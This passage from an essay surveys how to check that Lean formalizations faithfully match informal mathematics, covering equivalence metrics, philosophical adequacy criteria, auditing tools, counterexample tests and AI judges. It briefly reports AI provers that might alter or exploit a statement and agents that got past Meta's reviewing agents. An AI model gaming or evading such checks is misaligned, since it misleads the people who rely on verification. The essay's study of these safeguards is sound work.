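They illustrate this with the theorem that a group with an even number of elements has an element, other than the identity, that is its own inverse. One version writes the hypothesis as `Even (card G)`, and another says that the number of elements leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2. The proof of one version from the other converts the hypothesis and then applies the assumed theorem, which supplies all the group theory, as it should.

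But one of the eleven commands, `exact?`, searches Mathlib for a fact that finishes the proof. If Mathlib already contains the statement to be derived, the command can cite it. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) noticed that this could make unrelated theorems count as equivalent, so they restricted the command to the assumed statement. They also built a broader metric, BEq+, which replaces the AI model with a fixed list of strategies.

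BEq+ can still accept an unfaithful translation. An exercise in Walter Rudin's analysis textbook is to show that two disjoint closed sets in a metric space lie inside two disjoint open sets. One translation assumed that the closed sets have no point in common and concluded only that they are disjoint, which is the same thing. Li and colleagues found that BEq+ accepted this near-tautology as equivalent to the exercise. It derived the exercise from a Mathlib theorem that already contains the result. The proof script named the translation as an assumption, but the finished proof object didn't use it.

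Li and colleagues therefore specify which steps are allowed before any prover starts. Their relation, SemantEq, holds between two statements if a chain of such steps leads from each one to the other. There are four kinds of step:

- rearranging the logic, such as turning "A and B" into "B and A";
- rewriting part of a statement with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem from Mathlib;
- changing variables, by adding a new one or replacing one with a particular value;
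- weakening the statement, such as by dropping B from "A and B" or adding a hypothesis.

In a 1996 competition problem, for example, the reference statement multiplies a sum of 90 terms by 1/90, while the translation divides each term by 90. Two general facts about division and sums turn one into the other. The terms contain sines, but this step doesn't require proving the trigonometric identity that the problem is about.

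Li and colleagues prove that, without the library rewrites, this relation is stricter than provable equivalence. No chain leads from "0 ≤ x for every natural number x" to the same statement with "and x = x for every x" added, even though both are true, because the allowed steps can't add a new fact merely on the grounds that it is true.

The library rewrites are the weak point. Li and colleagues assume that an "if and only if" theorem in Mathlib usually connects two ways of saying the same thing, but some of these theorems are substantial results. For example, −1 is a square modulo a prime p exactly when p doesn't leave remainder 3 on division by 4. SemantEq treats a rewrite with this theorem as rephrasing, though a student asked to prove one side would not consider the other the same exercise. Li and colleagues concede that Mathlib doesn't always fit their assumption, and that some rewrites,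 whose hypotheses Mathlib can prove separately, can connect any two provably equivalent statements. The definition alone therefore doesn't rule out the collapse, so their programs add further restrictions.

Checks that require stricter proofs also miss correct translations. On one set of ProofNet translations, according to *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025), BEq recognized about 16% of the correct ones, and on a different set SemantEq's own search recognized about two-thirds. GTED instead represents each statement as a tree of operations and measures how much editing would turn one tree into the other, giving less weight to harmless changes such as renaming a variable. Because it doesn't use proofs, it can't score two statements as similar merely because both are theorems. But a small edit can change the meaning completely, as the wrong letter in Erdős problem 480 did.

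All these metrics compare a formal translation with a formal reference statement, so a translation that repeats a mistake in the reference passes. The metrics define when two formal statements mean the same thing, but someone still has to judge whether the reference means the same thing as the original text.

### Preserving inferences

Logicians had to compare formulas with ordinary sentences long before Lean existed, because they translated arguments into logic to study them. Georg Brun distinguishes three kinds of criteria for an adequate formula. The first requires the formula to match the sentence's meaning under a suitable interpretation, the second requires its symbols to correspond to expressions in the sentence, and the third requires it to come from a systematic procedure. Matching truth conditions helps little in mathematics. The sentences about odd numbers and primes, for example,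 are both true in every possible situation, so they have the same truth conditions.

In *Criteria for logical formalization* (2013), Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda look instead at the arguments in which a sentence appears. Reinmuth discusses two criteria from their later work in *Holistic Inferential Criteria of Adequate Formalization* (2020). The first, reliability, requires that if an argument containing the formula is logically valid, the corresponding arguments in ordinary language are intuitively correct.

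Suppose a student translates "some swans are black" as ∃x (Sx → Bx), "there is something such that, if it is a swan, it is black". In standard logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false, so anything that isn't a swan makes the formula true. The argument "this horse is not a swan, so some swans are black" would then be valid. Nobody would accept it in English, so the formula is unreliable. The correct formula is ∃x (Sx ∧ Bx), "something is both a swan and black".

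Reliability alone is too easy to achieve. Replacing "all horses are animals" with a single letter, p, would hardly ever lead to a bad argument, but it would miss many good ones. A traditional example, associated with the nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan, is "all horses are animals, so every head of a horse is the head of an animal". With single letters this becomes "p, so q", which is not valid. The argument becomes valid when the formulas include horses, animals and the relation "is the head of". Under Peregrin and Svoboda's second criterion, ambitiousness, a formula is therefore better if it accounts for more of the correct arguments in which the sentence occurs.

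These criteria can separate odd numbers from primes. The premises "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and "every odd number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2" together imply that infinitely many numbers leave remainder 1. If "primes" replaces "odd numbers" in the first premise only, the conclusion no longer follows from the premises alone. The comparison works only if the argument may use nothing except its stated premises, because with Mathlib the conclusion can be proved in both cases.

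Reinmuth finds a related problem within pure logic. The criteria apply to one formula at a time, and he argues that they "allow the trivialization of equivalence". Replacing a formula with a logically equivalent one never changes whether an argument is valid, even if it takes a long proof to show that the two are equivalent. Tests based only on validity therefore can't be used to pick out the formula that resembles the sentence. Reinmuth also points to arguments such as "this is a horse, so it is an animal", which are correct because of what their words mean but don't have a valid logical form. He proposes criteria that assess formalizations together, to distinguish between formulas whose equivalence is not trivial, and between arguments that are correct because of their logical form and those that are correct because of what their words mean.

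In *Adequate formalization*, Baumgartner and Lampert (2008) offer a necessary and sufficient criterion for an adequate formula. They conclude from it that logic can't be used to judge whether an informal argument is valid, only to make the argument's structure clear. Peregrin and Svoboda replied that treating formalization as an analysis of meaning causes more problems than it solves.

Baumgartner and Lampert's claim is plausible for an argument of two or three lines, because anyone who understands the sentences well enough to formalize them can usually already see whether the conclusion follows. It is less plausible for Fermat's Last Theorem. A reader can fully understand the one-line statement without knowing whether it is true, and the 13 million lines of Lean show that it is.

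### Carnap's explication and Strawson's objection

It is hard to judge a formula by the inferences it preserves when people disagree about those inferences or the original word is vague. Rudolf Carnap, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), suggested replacing such a word instead of translating it, which he called explication. One of his examples was "fish". The everyday word once covered whales, but zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes them, because more general truths hold of the remaining animals.

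Carnap gave four criteria for a good explication. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take its place in most uses, although large differences are allowed. It should have exact rules. It should be fruitful, which in mathematics means leading to many theorems. And it should be as simple as the other three requirements permit. Carnap thought it made no sense to ask whether an explication was right or wrong, since the old concept wasn't exact enough to settle the matter. One could only ask whether it was satisfactory, or better than another.

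Much of the mathematics in Mathlib began this way. People once thought of a continuous curve as one they could draw without lifting the pen. Nineteenth-century mathematicians replaced this with the ε-δ definition, which is exact and has led to many theorems. Under this definition, some functions that nobody could draw are also continuous, including ones so jagged that they have no slope at any point.

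Lean's division can be seen as another explication. It agrees with ordinary division wherever ordinary division is defined, it is exact, and it makes proofs shorter. Someone who objects to Lean setting 1/0 to 0 is asking for similarity, while Mathlib's contributors give more weight to fruitfulness and simplicity.

In a 1963 essay on Carnap, P. F. Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject. If a philosophical problem arises from the way people ordinarily use a word, an exact substitute doesn't solve it. He compared this to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many things, but that special tasks call for better tools.

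Which of them is right about a formal statement depends on the question it is meant to answer. The intermediate value theorem says that a continuous function that is negative at one point and positive at another is zero somewhere between them. If a student asks whether the theorem in their calculus textbook is true, the ε–δ version is the intended statement, and Strawson's objection does not apply. If a child asks whether a pencil line that starts below another line and ends above it must cross it, the theorem answers the question only if pencil lines are continuous in the mathematical sense, which no proof in Lean can establish.

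### Kreisel's squeezing argument

Sometimes an informal concept leaves no room for choice. Georg Kreisel showed this for logical validity in *Informal Rigour and Completeness Proofs* (1967). Informally, an argument is valid if its form alone guarantees that the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. This isn't an exact definition, because it doesn't say what counts as a possible case. But Kreisel could compare it with two exact concepts, for arguments in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not":

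1. If the conclusion follows from the premises by the standard rules of proof, then the argument is informally valid, because each rule plainly leads from truths to truths.
2. If the argument is informally valid, then no mathematical structure makes the premises true and the conclusion false, because such a structure would be a counterexample.
3. If no structure is a counterexample, then the conclusion follows by the standard rules. This is Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which he proved in 1929.

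The three steps form a circle, so the informal concept and the two precise ones apply to exactly the same arguments. Only the first two steps rely on anyone's understanding of "valid", and they are hard to deny.

The area of a disc works in a similar way. Whatever people mean by "area", a disc must have at least the area of any polygon inside it and at most the area of any polygon around it. As the polygons gain sides, these two bounds approach the same number, so the disc's area can only be that number.

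But the squeeze doesn't settle the area of the set of points in a unit square whose coordinates are both fractions. No polygon fits inside this set, and any finite collection of polygons that covers it has a total area of at least 1, so the squeeze allows any answer from 0 to 1. Mathematicians today say 0, using Henri Lebesgue's definition, which they adopted because it works so well. A formal definition of area is therefore wrong if it doesn't give the intended value for the disc, but for the set of fractions it is partly an explication.

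A squeezing argument therefore gives the strongest kind of evidence that a formal definition is faithful, but it needs a theorem showing that the two formal notions bounding the informal one coincide. In second-order logic, which can also quantify over all properties, no set of rules is complete, so Kreisel's third step fails. Mathlib's two theorems about `riemannZeta` are a comparable success, since together they determine its value everywhere except at 1.

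### Is faithful translation uncomputable?

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI system could translate faithfully in every case, however good it became. They imagine a textbook that begins with a program for listing polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The polynomial at position e in the list is p_e, and its variables are n and x₁, ..., x_k. The author picks a particular e and makes three remarks:

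- Let n_e be the least natural number n for which p_e(n, x₁, ..., x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, ..., x_k.
- Let r_e = 1/(n_e + 1).
- Obviously, (r_e + 1)² = r_e² + 2r_e + 1.

The phrase "the least natural number" in the last remark carries a hidden assumption that such a number exists. If the equation has a solution for every n, there is no such number, so n_e and r_e don't exist and the remark's school algebra doesn't apply to anything.

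Bastounis and colleagues then require a trustworthy translator to produce a faithful translation if r_e exists and to report that there is nothing to translate if it doesn't. It must always give one of these answers, so anyone who had such a translator could find out, for every e, whether n_e exists.

Bastounis and colleagues use the solution to Hilbert's tenth problem to show that no program can do this. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a method of deciding whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has whole-number solutions. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, completed the proof that no such method exists. Together they showed that for any program, there is a polynomial equation containing n that has a solution exactly when the program eventually stops on input n. Nine unknowns besides n are enough, which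 is why Bastounis and colleagues require k to be at least 9.

For these equations, n_e exists exactly when there is some input on which the program runs for ever. Deciding this is even harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program stops on one given input. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem in general. With a device that could answer every halting question, one could check the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on until finding one on which the program runs for ever. But if the program stops on every input, this search never ends, and logicians have proved that no other method using the device always works either.

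Bastounis and colleagues make the question harder still by adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of n_e. With enough layers, its difficulty exceeds any given finite level of a standard hierarchy. This is what they mean by saying that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem".

One might hope that Lean would catch the bad cases. An AI system could keep trying translations until Lean accepted one, and if r_e didn't exist, Lean would presumably reject them all. Bastounis and colleagues show that it wouldn't, using the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n. (It has only two unknowns, so here anyone can see the answer.) The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so n_e doesn't exist. But a translator can write:

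`noncomputable def n_e : Nat := sInf {n : Nat | B_e n}`

Here `B_e n` means that the equation has no solution for that n, and `sInf` returns the least number in a set. This set is empty, so `sInf` returns the junk value 0. The code therefore sets r_e to 1, although the definition in the text gives it no value. The claim becomes 2² = 1 + 2 + 1, which Lean accepts.

The mathematics is correct, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the slogan suggests. The objections that follow are analysis rather than published replies.

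The theorem is about the worst case. It rules out a translator that gives the right answer for every e, but not one that translates every sentence in a real textbook correctly, and it doesn't estimate how often mistakes will occur. Similarly, the halting problem doesn't prevent engineers from proving that particular programs stop. The theorem also doesn't apply to a translator that may answer "I don't know", and Bastounis and colleagues say that an AI translator must do so in many cases. The errors found in real translations, such as a wrong variable or a rounded exponent, have not involved uncomputable questions.

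Human translators face the same limit. The proof assumes nothing about AI systems except that they are programs, so it covers any method that a computer could carry out, including one that a person follows by hand. An ordinary Lean expert can't look at an arbitrary program and tell whether it stops on every input, even if some philosophers are right that human mathematicians can do more than any computer. The theorem therefore gives no reason to trust people over AI systems with this task. A careful person would ask the author or write down the assumption.

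The most serious challenge to the argument is that a translator can write down the assumption that n_e exists, which raises the question of what a faithful translator has to do. The Lean theorem can include the hypothesis `(h : ∃ n, B_e n)`, which says that a suitable n exists, and define n_e as the least such number. The translator can write this for every e without knowing whether the hypothesis is true. Bastounis and colleagues could answer that the textbook states its claim without any "if". The translator can then put the existence of n_e into the claim itself: "there is a least such n, and the equation holds for it". For x₁ + x₂ − n this statement is false, which is a reasonable result for a mistaken text. Translators don't have to know whether a statement is true in order to write it. Mathlib's contributors, for example, could state the Riemann hypothesis without a proof.

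Whether that version is faithful depends on an old dispute about the word "the". Bertrand Russell argued in 1905 that "the present King of France is bald" asserts, among other things, that there is a King of France, so the sentence is false. Strawson replied in 1950 that a speaker presupposes the king's existence without asserting it, so if there is no king, the sentence is neither true nor false. If Russell is right, every version of the textbook's claim has a faithful translation, and the translator never has to refuse. The impossibility argument depends on something closer to Strawson's view, on which a claim about a nonexistent number has no faithful counterpart in Lean. Even then, a version with the explicit hypothesis would show readers what the author had assumed, so they could question it, while the version with `sInf` gives them no sign that the author assumed anything.

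## Ways to check that the right statement was proved

An explicit hypothesis states what an author assumed, but somebody still has to read it. Reading is the oldest check on a formal statement. Most other checks either reduce how much people have to read or catch what they overlook.

### Auditing the Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. It was about 300 pages long and relied on tens of thousands of lines of computer code, and after five years the referees said they were only "99% certain" of it. In January 2003, according to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2017), Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof. The project was completed in 2014 after about 20 person-years of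 work.

Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, complained in 2016 that such projects had received little independent scrutiny. He proposed that an outside expert audit each one, paying no attention to the team's reputation, and he carried out a partial audit of Flyspeck himself. The auditor reruns the files, looks for added axioms, considers known weaknesses of the proof assistant, and makes sure that the screen isn't displaying formulas misleadingly. The auditor also has to ask whether the final theorem is the right one. The main part of Flyspeck, written in the proof assistant HOL Light, ends with this theorem:

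`import_tame_classification /\ the_nonlinear_inequalities ==> the_kepler_conjecture`

The two claims on the left together imply the one on the right. One is a classification of certain graphs, which comes from a different proof assistant, Isabelle. The other is a set of about 23,000 inequalities, which HOL Light proved in roughly 600 separate sessions. An auditor has to check that those other runs proved exactly what this theorem assumes.

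The name on the right proves nothing about its meaning, so the auditor has to look up its definition. It concerns any set V of points in space that are at least 2 apart, which are the centres of spheres of radius 1. For each V there must be a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, the number of points of V within distance r of the origin is at most

πr³/√18 + cr².

This bound doesn't look much like Kepler's claim, but a short calculation connects them. A sphere of radius 1 has volume 4π/3 and a ball of radius r has volume 4πr³/3, so N spheres fill a fraction N/r³ of the ball, ignoring the few that stick out at its edge. Dividing the bound by r³ gives π/√18 + c/r, and the second term vanishes as r grows. The auditor should also look up how HOL Light counts points, because its counting function returns a meaningless number for an infinite set. That doesn't matter here, because a ball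 can contain only finitely many points that are at least 2 apart.

A reader can make these checks without reading the 450,000 lines of proof scripts, but has to be able to do the calculation and think to ask about infinite sets. Experts miss such problems too, as they did with the vector spaces in ProofNet.

### Tools that find the relevant definitions

In a large project, even finding the definitions takes work. *MechAlign* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called LeanTrace that finds them automatically. It lists every definition mentioned in a theorem's statement, then every definition mentioned in those, and continues until it finds nothing new. It skips all proofs, and for definitions from Mathlib it records only the name and type and goes no further.

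One test of LeanTrace used a project from OpenAI. The accompanying paper proves the existence of a two-dimensional shape, made by gluing triangles together, with certain unusual properties. The Lean theorem reads, in full, `theorem main : MainStatement`, so a reader can't tell from that line what was proved. LeanTrace reduced the project's 4,550 declarations, spread over 417 files, to 24. One of them defines a `FiniteComplex` as a number n together with a complex on n vertices. This n doesn't set the dimension, and nothing else in the 24 declarations limits the shape to two dimensions. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker than the paper's, because a shape of any dimension with those properties would satisfy it.

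OpenAI discloses this omission in its notes on the project. But when Shen and colleagues gave OpenAI's Astra model access to the whole project and asked for a review, it focused on details of the proof and reported that the statement matched the paper.

Across 201 main results from OpenAI's projects, the median statement depended on 17 declarations outside Mathlib, few enough for a person to read. The largest depended on 1,041. Stopping at Mathlib keeps the lists short but hides some errors. LeanTrace would show that the faulty `StationaryPoint` definition uses `deriv`, but not that `deriv` returns 0 at a corner.

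The reader also needs a trustworthy description of what the theorem should mean. Shen and colleagues prepared 200 further review tasks from Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but took the English descriptions from documentation generated from the Lean code. If the code is wrong, such a description will probably be wrong in the same way. The researchers have not yet measured how much LeanTrace improves a reviewer's accuracy.

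### Keeping the statement away from the prover

Reading the statement is little use if the AI system can change it afterwards. Keeping a trusted copy in a separate file, as the Lean community did for the Riemann hypothesis, guards against this. Lean's Comparator then checks that the AI system's theorem has the same statement and underlying definitions as the trusted copy, and that its proof uses only approved axioms. It also rejects commands such as `native_decide`, which, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain, makes the result depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

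Boris Alexeev took a similar precaution with Erdős Problem 367. According to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, Aristotle completed the Lean proof, but Alexeev wrote the final statement by hand so that the AI system couldn't exploit it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend some easier precautions for anyone who publishes Lean problems. Turning off the setting `autoImplicit` makes Lean report an undeclared name like `pi` as an error. Writing `proof_wanted` instead of leaving a `sorry` prevents a prover from citing the unproved statement as a known fact. They also ask people to state which versions of Lean and Mathlib they used, since definitions can change between versions.

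These checks guarantee that the AI system proved the statement it was given, but not that a person chose the right statement. For example, a project on Reservoir concerns the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Its theorem, `erdos_unit_distance_uniform_constant_false`, has a complete proof that uses only Lean's three standard axioms. According to a note, this theorem is weaker than another, `erdos_unit_distance_conjecture_false`, which requires at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above 0. Comparator could confirm a proof of either theorem, so a reader needs the note, or a careful look at both statements, to know which result was proved.

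### Testing a statement on examples

Programmers test code by running it on inputs for which they know the answer, and people can test a formal statement in much the same way. Mohammad and Sheikh provide a good example in three Lean versions of the extreme value theorem, which states that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A compact set of real numbers is one that is closed and bounded, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included. Each version assumes that K is compact and that f is continuous on K:

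- Version A also assumes that K is not empty, and concludes `∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`.
- Version B has the same conclusion but omits the assumption that K is not empty.
- Version C keeps the assumption but concludes `∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x`.

Only version A is faithful. Version B is false, because the empty set is compact and contains no x. Version C is true but trivial, since for each y we can take x = y.

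A search for counterexamples would catch B, because the empty set is among the first things to try. Nitpick, a tool for Isabelle, translates the statement into a logic problem about a small, finite world, then uses a solver to look for a case in which the hypotheses hold and the conclusion fails. Another Isabelle tool, Quickcheck, tries random values. Such searches are harder in Lean, whose types are more complicated, though the tool Chako now connects Lean to a similar search program. In the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the counterexample checker found 79 of the 398 proven faults. These searches do badly when the smallest counterexample is large or infinite, and can never catch C, which has no counterexamples.

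One can also try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, which is how the audit found vacuous theorems. If the attempt fails, the prover may have missed a contradiction, so it is safer to construct an example that satisfies all the hypotheses. For the extreme value theorem, K could be the interval from 0 to 1 and f(x) could be x. All three versions of the theorem pass this test. Trying it on the problem about ubiquitous words would have shown that no word satisfied the hypotheses.

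Testing the conclusion alone in a case where it should fail helps to catch C. Let K be the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, and let f(x) = x. Then f has no maximum on K, because for any number in K there is a larger one in K. A's conclusion is false here, as it should be, but C's is still true, so C's conclusion can't mean that f has a maximum. Testing the conclusion without the hypotheses avoids the problem that all theorems are provably equivalent, because the conclusion alone is true of some functions and false of others.

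Someone still has to think of the right example. A person who forgot about the empty set when writing the theorem may well forget it again when testing.

### When the proof is too easy

If an AI system solves a problem overnight that occupied experts for years, someone should reread the statement. Alexeev recounted in December 2025 that the errors in Erdős problems 480 and 56 were found this way.

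Problem 480 asks whether every infinite sequence of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃, … between 0 and 1 has infinitely many pairs m and n for which

|xₘ₊ₙ − xₘ| ≤ 1/(√5 · n).

Because of the mix-up between m and n, the Lean version allows n to be 0. When n is 0, the left side is xₘ − xₘ, which is 0, and the right side is 1/0, which Lean also evaluates as 0. Every m therefore works, and the theorem can be proved in a line or two. The mathematician John Baez describes what Aristotle found as a trivial proof, while Alexeev describes a counterexample. Either result should make a reader suspicious of the statement.

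Problem 56 concerns sets of whole numbers from 1 to N that don't contain k + 1 numbers of which no two share a factor greater than 1. The multiples of the first k primes form such a set, and the conjecture was that no other such set is larger. The case where N and k are both 2 shows how a counterexample as small as Aristotle's is possible. The set {1, 2} qualifies because it has fewer than three members. The first two primes are 2 and 3, and the only multiple of either up to 2 is 2 itself, so the conjecture's set is {2}, which is smaller than {1, 2}. Requiring N to be at least the kth prime rules this case out.

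In both cases people already knew roughly how hard the problem was. Nobody knows how hard an obscure lemma should be, which is why AlphaProof's quick success on the inequality with the wrong exponent didn't immediately make people suspicious. An easy proof may also be legitimate, as Aristotle's proof of Problem 124 was for the problem as printed. And many errors leave a problem hard. For example, OpenAI's theorem about the two-dimensional shape still needed a long proof even though the statement omitted the dimension.

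The difficulty of proving or disproving a formal statement is only weak evidence that it is the right statement. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests whether AI systems can prove or disprove 68 open Erdős problems in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. It would probably have scored much higher if many of the Lean statements had contained slips like the one in Problem 480. But a subtler error could have turned one hard problem into a different hard problem without raising the score much.

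### Comparing separate versions

Two people can formalize a definition independently and then try to prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. If one of them made a mistake, the proof should fail. An exercise in Rudin's analysis textbook shows why this is worth doing. The exercise is to prove that every closed set in a certain kind of space is the union of a perfect set and a countable one. A perfect set is a closed set without isolated points. Mathlib had no definition of "perfect" when the ProofNet benchmark first appeared, so the benchmark's original version required the set to be closed and equal to its set of cluster points. A later version uses Mathlib's own `Perfect`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that a mathematician would treat the two definitions as interchangeable on paper, but in Lean somebody has to prove that they are equivalent.

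Whether that proof succeeds depends on what "cluster point" means. In many textbooks, a cluster point of a set must have other points of the set arbitrarily close to it. Mathlib's `ClusterPt` is looser and also includes isolated points of the set. With `ClusterPt`, every closed set equals its set of cluster points and would count as perfect, even {0}, which is not perfect. The exercise would then be trivial, since any closed set is the union of itself and the empty set. Anyone trying to prove the two definitions equivalent would get stuck on {0}, but the method would miss the error if both people had made the same mistake.

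A check that takes less work is to have an AI model translate the Lean statement back into English without seeing the original, and then compare the two English versions. A literal translation of version C would be "for every y in K there is an x in K at which f is at least as large", which is plainly not the extreme value theorem. But a model that recognizes which theorem the statement resembles may write what the author presumably meant. It may also rely on a name, so that `StationaryPoint` is translated as "stationary point" and the faulty definition goes unnoticed.

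Mohammad and Sheikh's fingerprints test a statement's consequences instead. An AI model reads the original text and proposes test statements, or probes. A suitable probe for version B is "the empty set contains a point", which follows from B but should not follow from the extreme value theorem. For version C, a probe could be 0 = 0. Lean can derive C from it almost immediately, but deriving A takes a nontrivial proof. This probe works only if the prover is too weak to find the extreme value theorem in Mathlib.

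To choose useful probes, the method makes deliberately wrong copies of the original text, for example by swapping two quantifiers or dropping a hypothesis. It then asks the AI model for statements that distinguish the original from each copy. Mohammad and Sheikh compared this method with several others, all at a false-alarm rate of about 3% or less:

| Check | Wrong translations detected |
|---|---|
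| See whether the Lean code compiles | 11.4% |
| Compare its wording with a reference version | 30.1% |
| Try to prove it | 41.2% |
| Translate it back into English | 58.9% |
| Ask an AI judge | 63.3% |
| Probe its consequences | 89.6% |

The last figure comes from a workshop paper and probably overstates how well the method works, because Mohammad and Sheikh produced the wrong translations with fixed rules that create the same four kinds of error the probes target. The abstract also gives 41.2% as the result for compiling, whereas the detailed results give it for attempted proofs. A smaller test on 384 translations by an AI system is better evidence. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the probes agreed with experts at 0.77 and an AI judge at 0.58, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.81.

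One of the paper's own examples shows that the probes can miss a false statement. The text is "every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective", meaning that if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two elements to the same place. The Lean version used monoids, which are like groups except that one can't always undo the operation. The probes found no difference, and Mohammad and Sheikh class this as convention drift, but the monoid version is false. One counterexample is the map from the natural numbers with addition to {0, 1}, with the operation of taking the larger number, that sends 0 to 0 and every other number to 1. It preserves the structure and sends only 0 to 0, yet sends both 1 and 2 to 1. A search for small counterexamples might have found this. Their separate test, which compares the types in the Lean code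 with those the text suggests, did flag the monoids.

How useful these checks are also depends on how many translations are wrong. If 19.4% are wrong, as in Mohammad and Sheikh's 384 translations, then out of 1,000 translations their method would catch about 174 of the 194 bad ones and raise 24 false alarms. If only 1% are wrong, which is closer to the rate for the newest models, it would catch 9 of the 10 bad ones but raise 30 false alarms, so about three in four alarms would be false.

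### How good are AI judges?

Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 92 problems with known errors and asked about six kinds of error in each, making 552 questions. The model flagged 91% of the errors (a recall of 0.91), but only about one in four of its warnings was right (a precision of 0.24). Together with its overall accuracy of 54.6%, these figures imply that it raised roughly 320 warnings to catch about 77 of 84 errors. A person who followed up every warning would still do more than half the work of answering all 552 questions themselves, and would miss a few errors.

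The same model did much better on MA-Align, Patel and colleagues' set of 200 Lean translations from graduate textbooks, where it agreed with human labels on 86% of definitions and 80% of statements. The task was easier in that the model had to give only one verdict per translation. Patel and colleagues had also tuned the instructions for GPT-5.2 and included examples from the same collection of textbooks. An AI judge's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the task and the instructions.

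The best recent result is from October 2026, when Feng and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the text, the Lean code and all the relevant context. The average of its accuracy on faithful translations and its accuracy on unfaithful ones was 93.1%. But Astra was far worse at explaining its verdicts. It located every defect in only 34.3% of the faulty translations, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. When there were exactly two, it usually found one of them. Someone who corrects the defect Astra reports should therefore have the new version checked again.

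High overall scores can also hide a judge's failure to reject bad translations. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, use Lean to find the first mistake in a written proof. Before trusting Lean's result on any step, their system has an AI judge give the translation marks between 0 and 1 for its premises (P), its conclusion (C) and its overall sense (H). It combines them as

√(P × C) × H,

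so a translation that gets the conclusion completely wrong scores 0, however good the rest is. This gate clearly helps. When Wang and colleagues disabled or loosened it, the system's accuracy on 350 olympiad proofs fell from 81.4% to 70.9%.

Two experts then reviewed 135 translations that the gate had judged. The gate had accepted 105 of the 115 faithful translations and 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones. Its precision was therefore 89% (105 out of 118), compared with 85% if it had accepted everything. Of the 13 unfaithful translations it accepted, some added assumptions, some weakened conclusions and some were trivial. The gate may have missed these because the system rewrites a rejected translation, using the judge's comments, until the judge accepts it, so the errors that remain are the ones this judge tends to miss. Similarly, agents found subtler ways to get past Meta's reviewing agents.

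### When the judge shares the translator's mistakes

If two judges each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% of errors will get past both. If they always miss the same errors, the second judge adds nothing. Judges built from the same model or trained on similar data are probably somewhere in between, as are a judge and the model that wrote the translation.

The existing evidence on this is indirect. The model gpt-oss-120b wrote all of the translations in MA-Align. As a judge, it got only 61% or 65% of the statements right, depending on the instructions, compared with 80% for GPT-5.2. It may have been unable to detect its own mistakes, or it may simply be a poor judge, since some models that hadn't written the translations did just as badly. Astra's failure to detect the missing dimension in OpenAI's project is also suggestive, because OpenAI was behind Astra too, but it is a single case.

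There is better evidence that asking one model repeatedly doesn't help much. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, look for the first mistake in each of 200 pieces of reasoning, and took a majority vote over as many as 241 answers. A single answer was right 51.6% of the time on average, and the vote of all 241 was right 51.0% of the time. On 90 of the 200 problems, the model gave the same answer all 241 times. This experiment tested errors in reasoning rather than translation, but Feng and colleagues found much the same with translations, where their eight models on average missed nearly two-thirds of the defects in all three attempts.

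Feng and colleagues also found a way a translator and a judge could easily make the same mistake. Astra recognized only 28.2% of their 85 translations that cannot be judged without the surrounding text as undecidable, and it usually filled the gap with its own assumption. With the context restored, it judged both the faithful and the unfaithful reading correctly 96.9% of the time, so the mathematics was not the obstacle. If a translator made the same unstated assumption, its Lean code would match that assumption and the judge would approve it.

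A judge from another company may make different assumptions, and a counterexample search doesn't depend on any assumptions about the English. Shen and colleagues also let their AI reviewer answer "undetermined" and require it to support its verdict with quotations from both the text and the Lean code. A program then checks that the quotations are genuine. This prevents the reviewer from inventing evidence, but a person still has to judge whether the quoted passages mean the same thing.

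## Moral and philosophical arguments checked by machine

The best-studied machine-checked argument outside mathematics is Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God, from a 1970 manuscript. Gödel did most of the translation into symbols himself, but his axioms contradict each other. *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, by Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, reports that nobody noticed this until 2013, when the automated prover Leo-II found the contradiction.

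### Gödel's definition of essence

The argument uses modal logic, which adds the symbols □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly". Logicians usually explain them with possible worlds: □A is true in a world if A is true in every world that is possible from there. Gödel leaves one notion undefined, that of a positive property. A being is God-like if it has every positive property. His assumptions include these:

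- A property and its negation are never both positive.
- If a positive property necessarily brings another property with it, that property is positive too.
- Necessary existence is positive.

A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there is necessarily something with that essence. Everything then depends on what an essence is. In Gödel's manuscript, a property φ is an essence of x under this condition:

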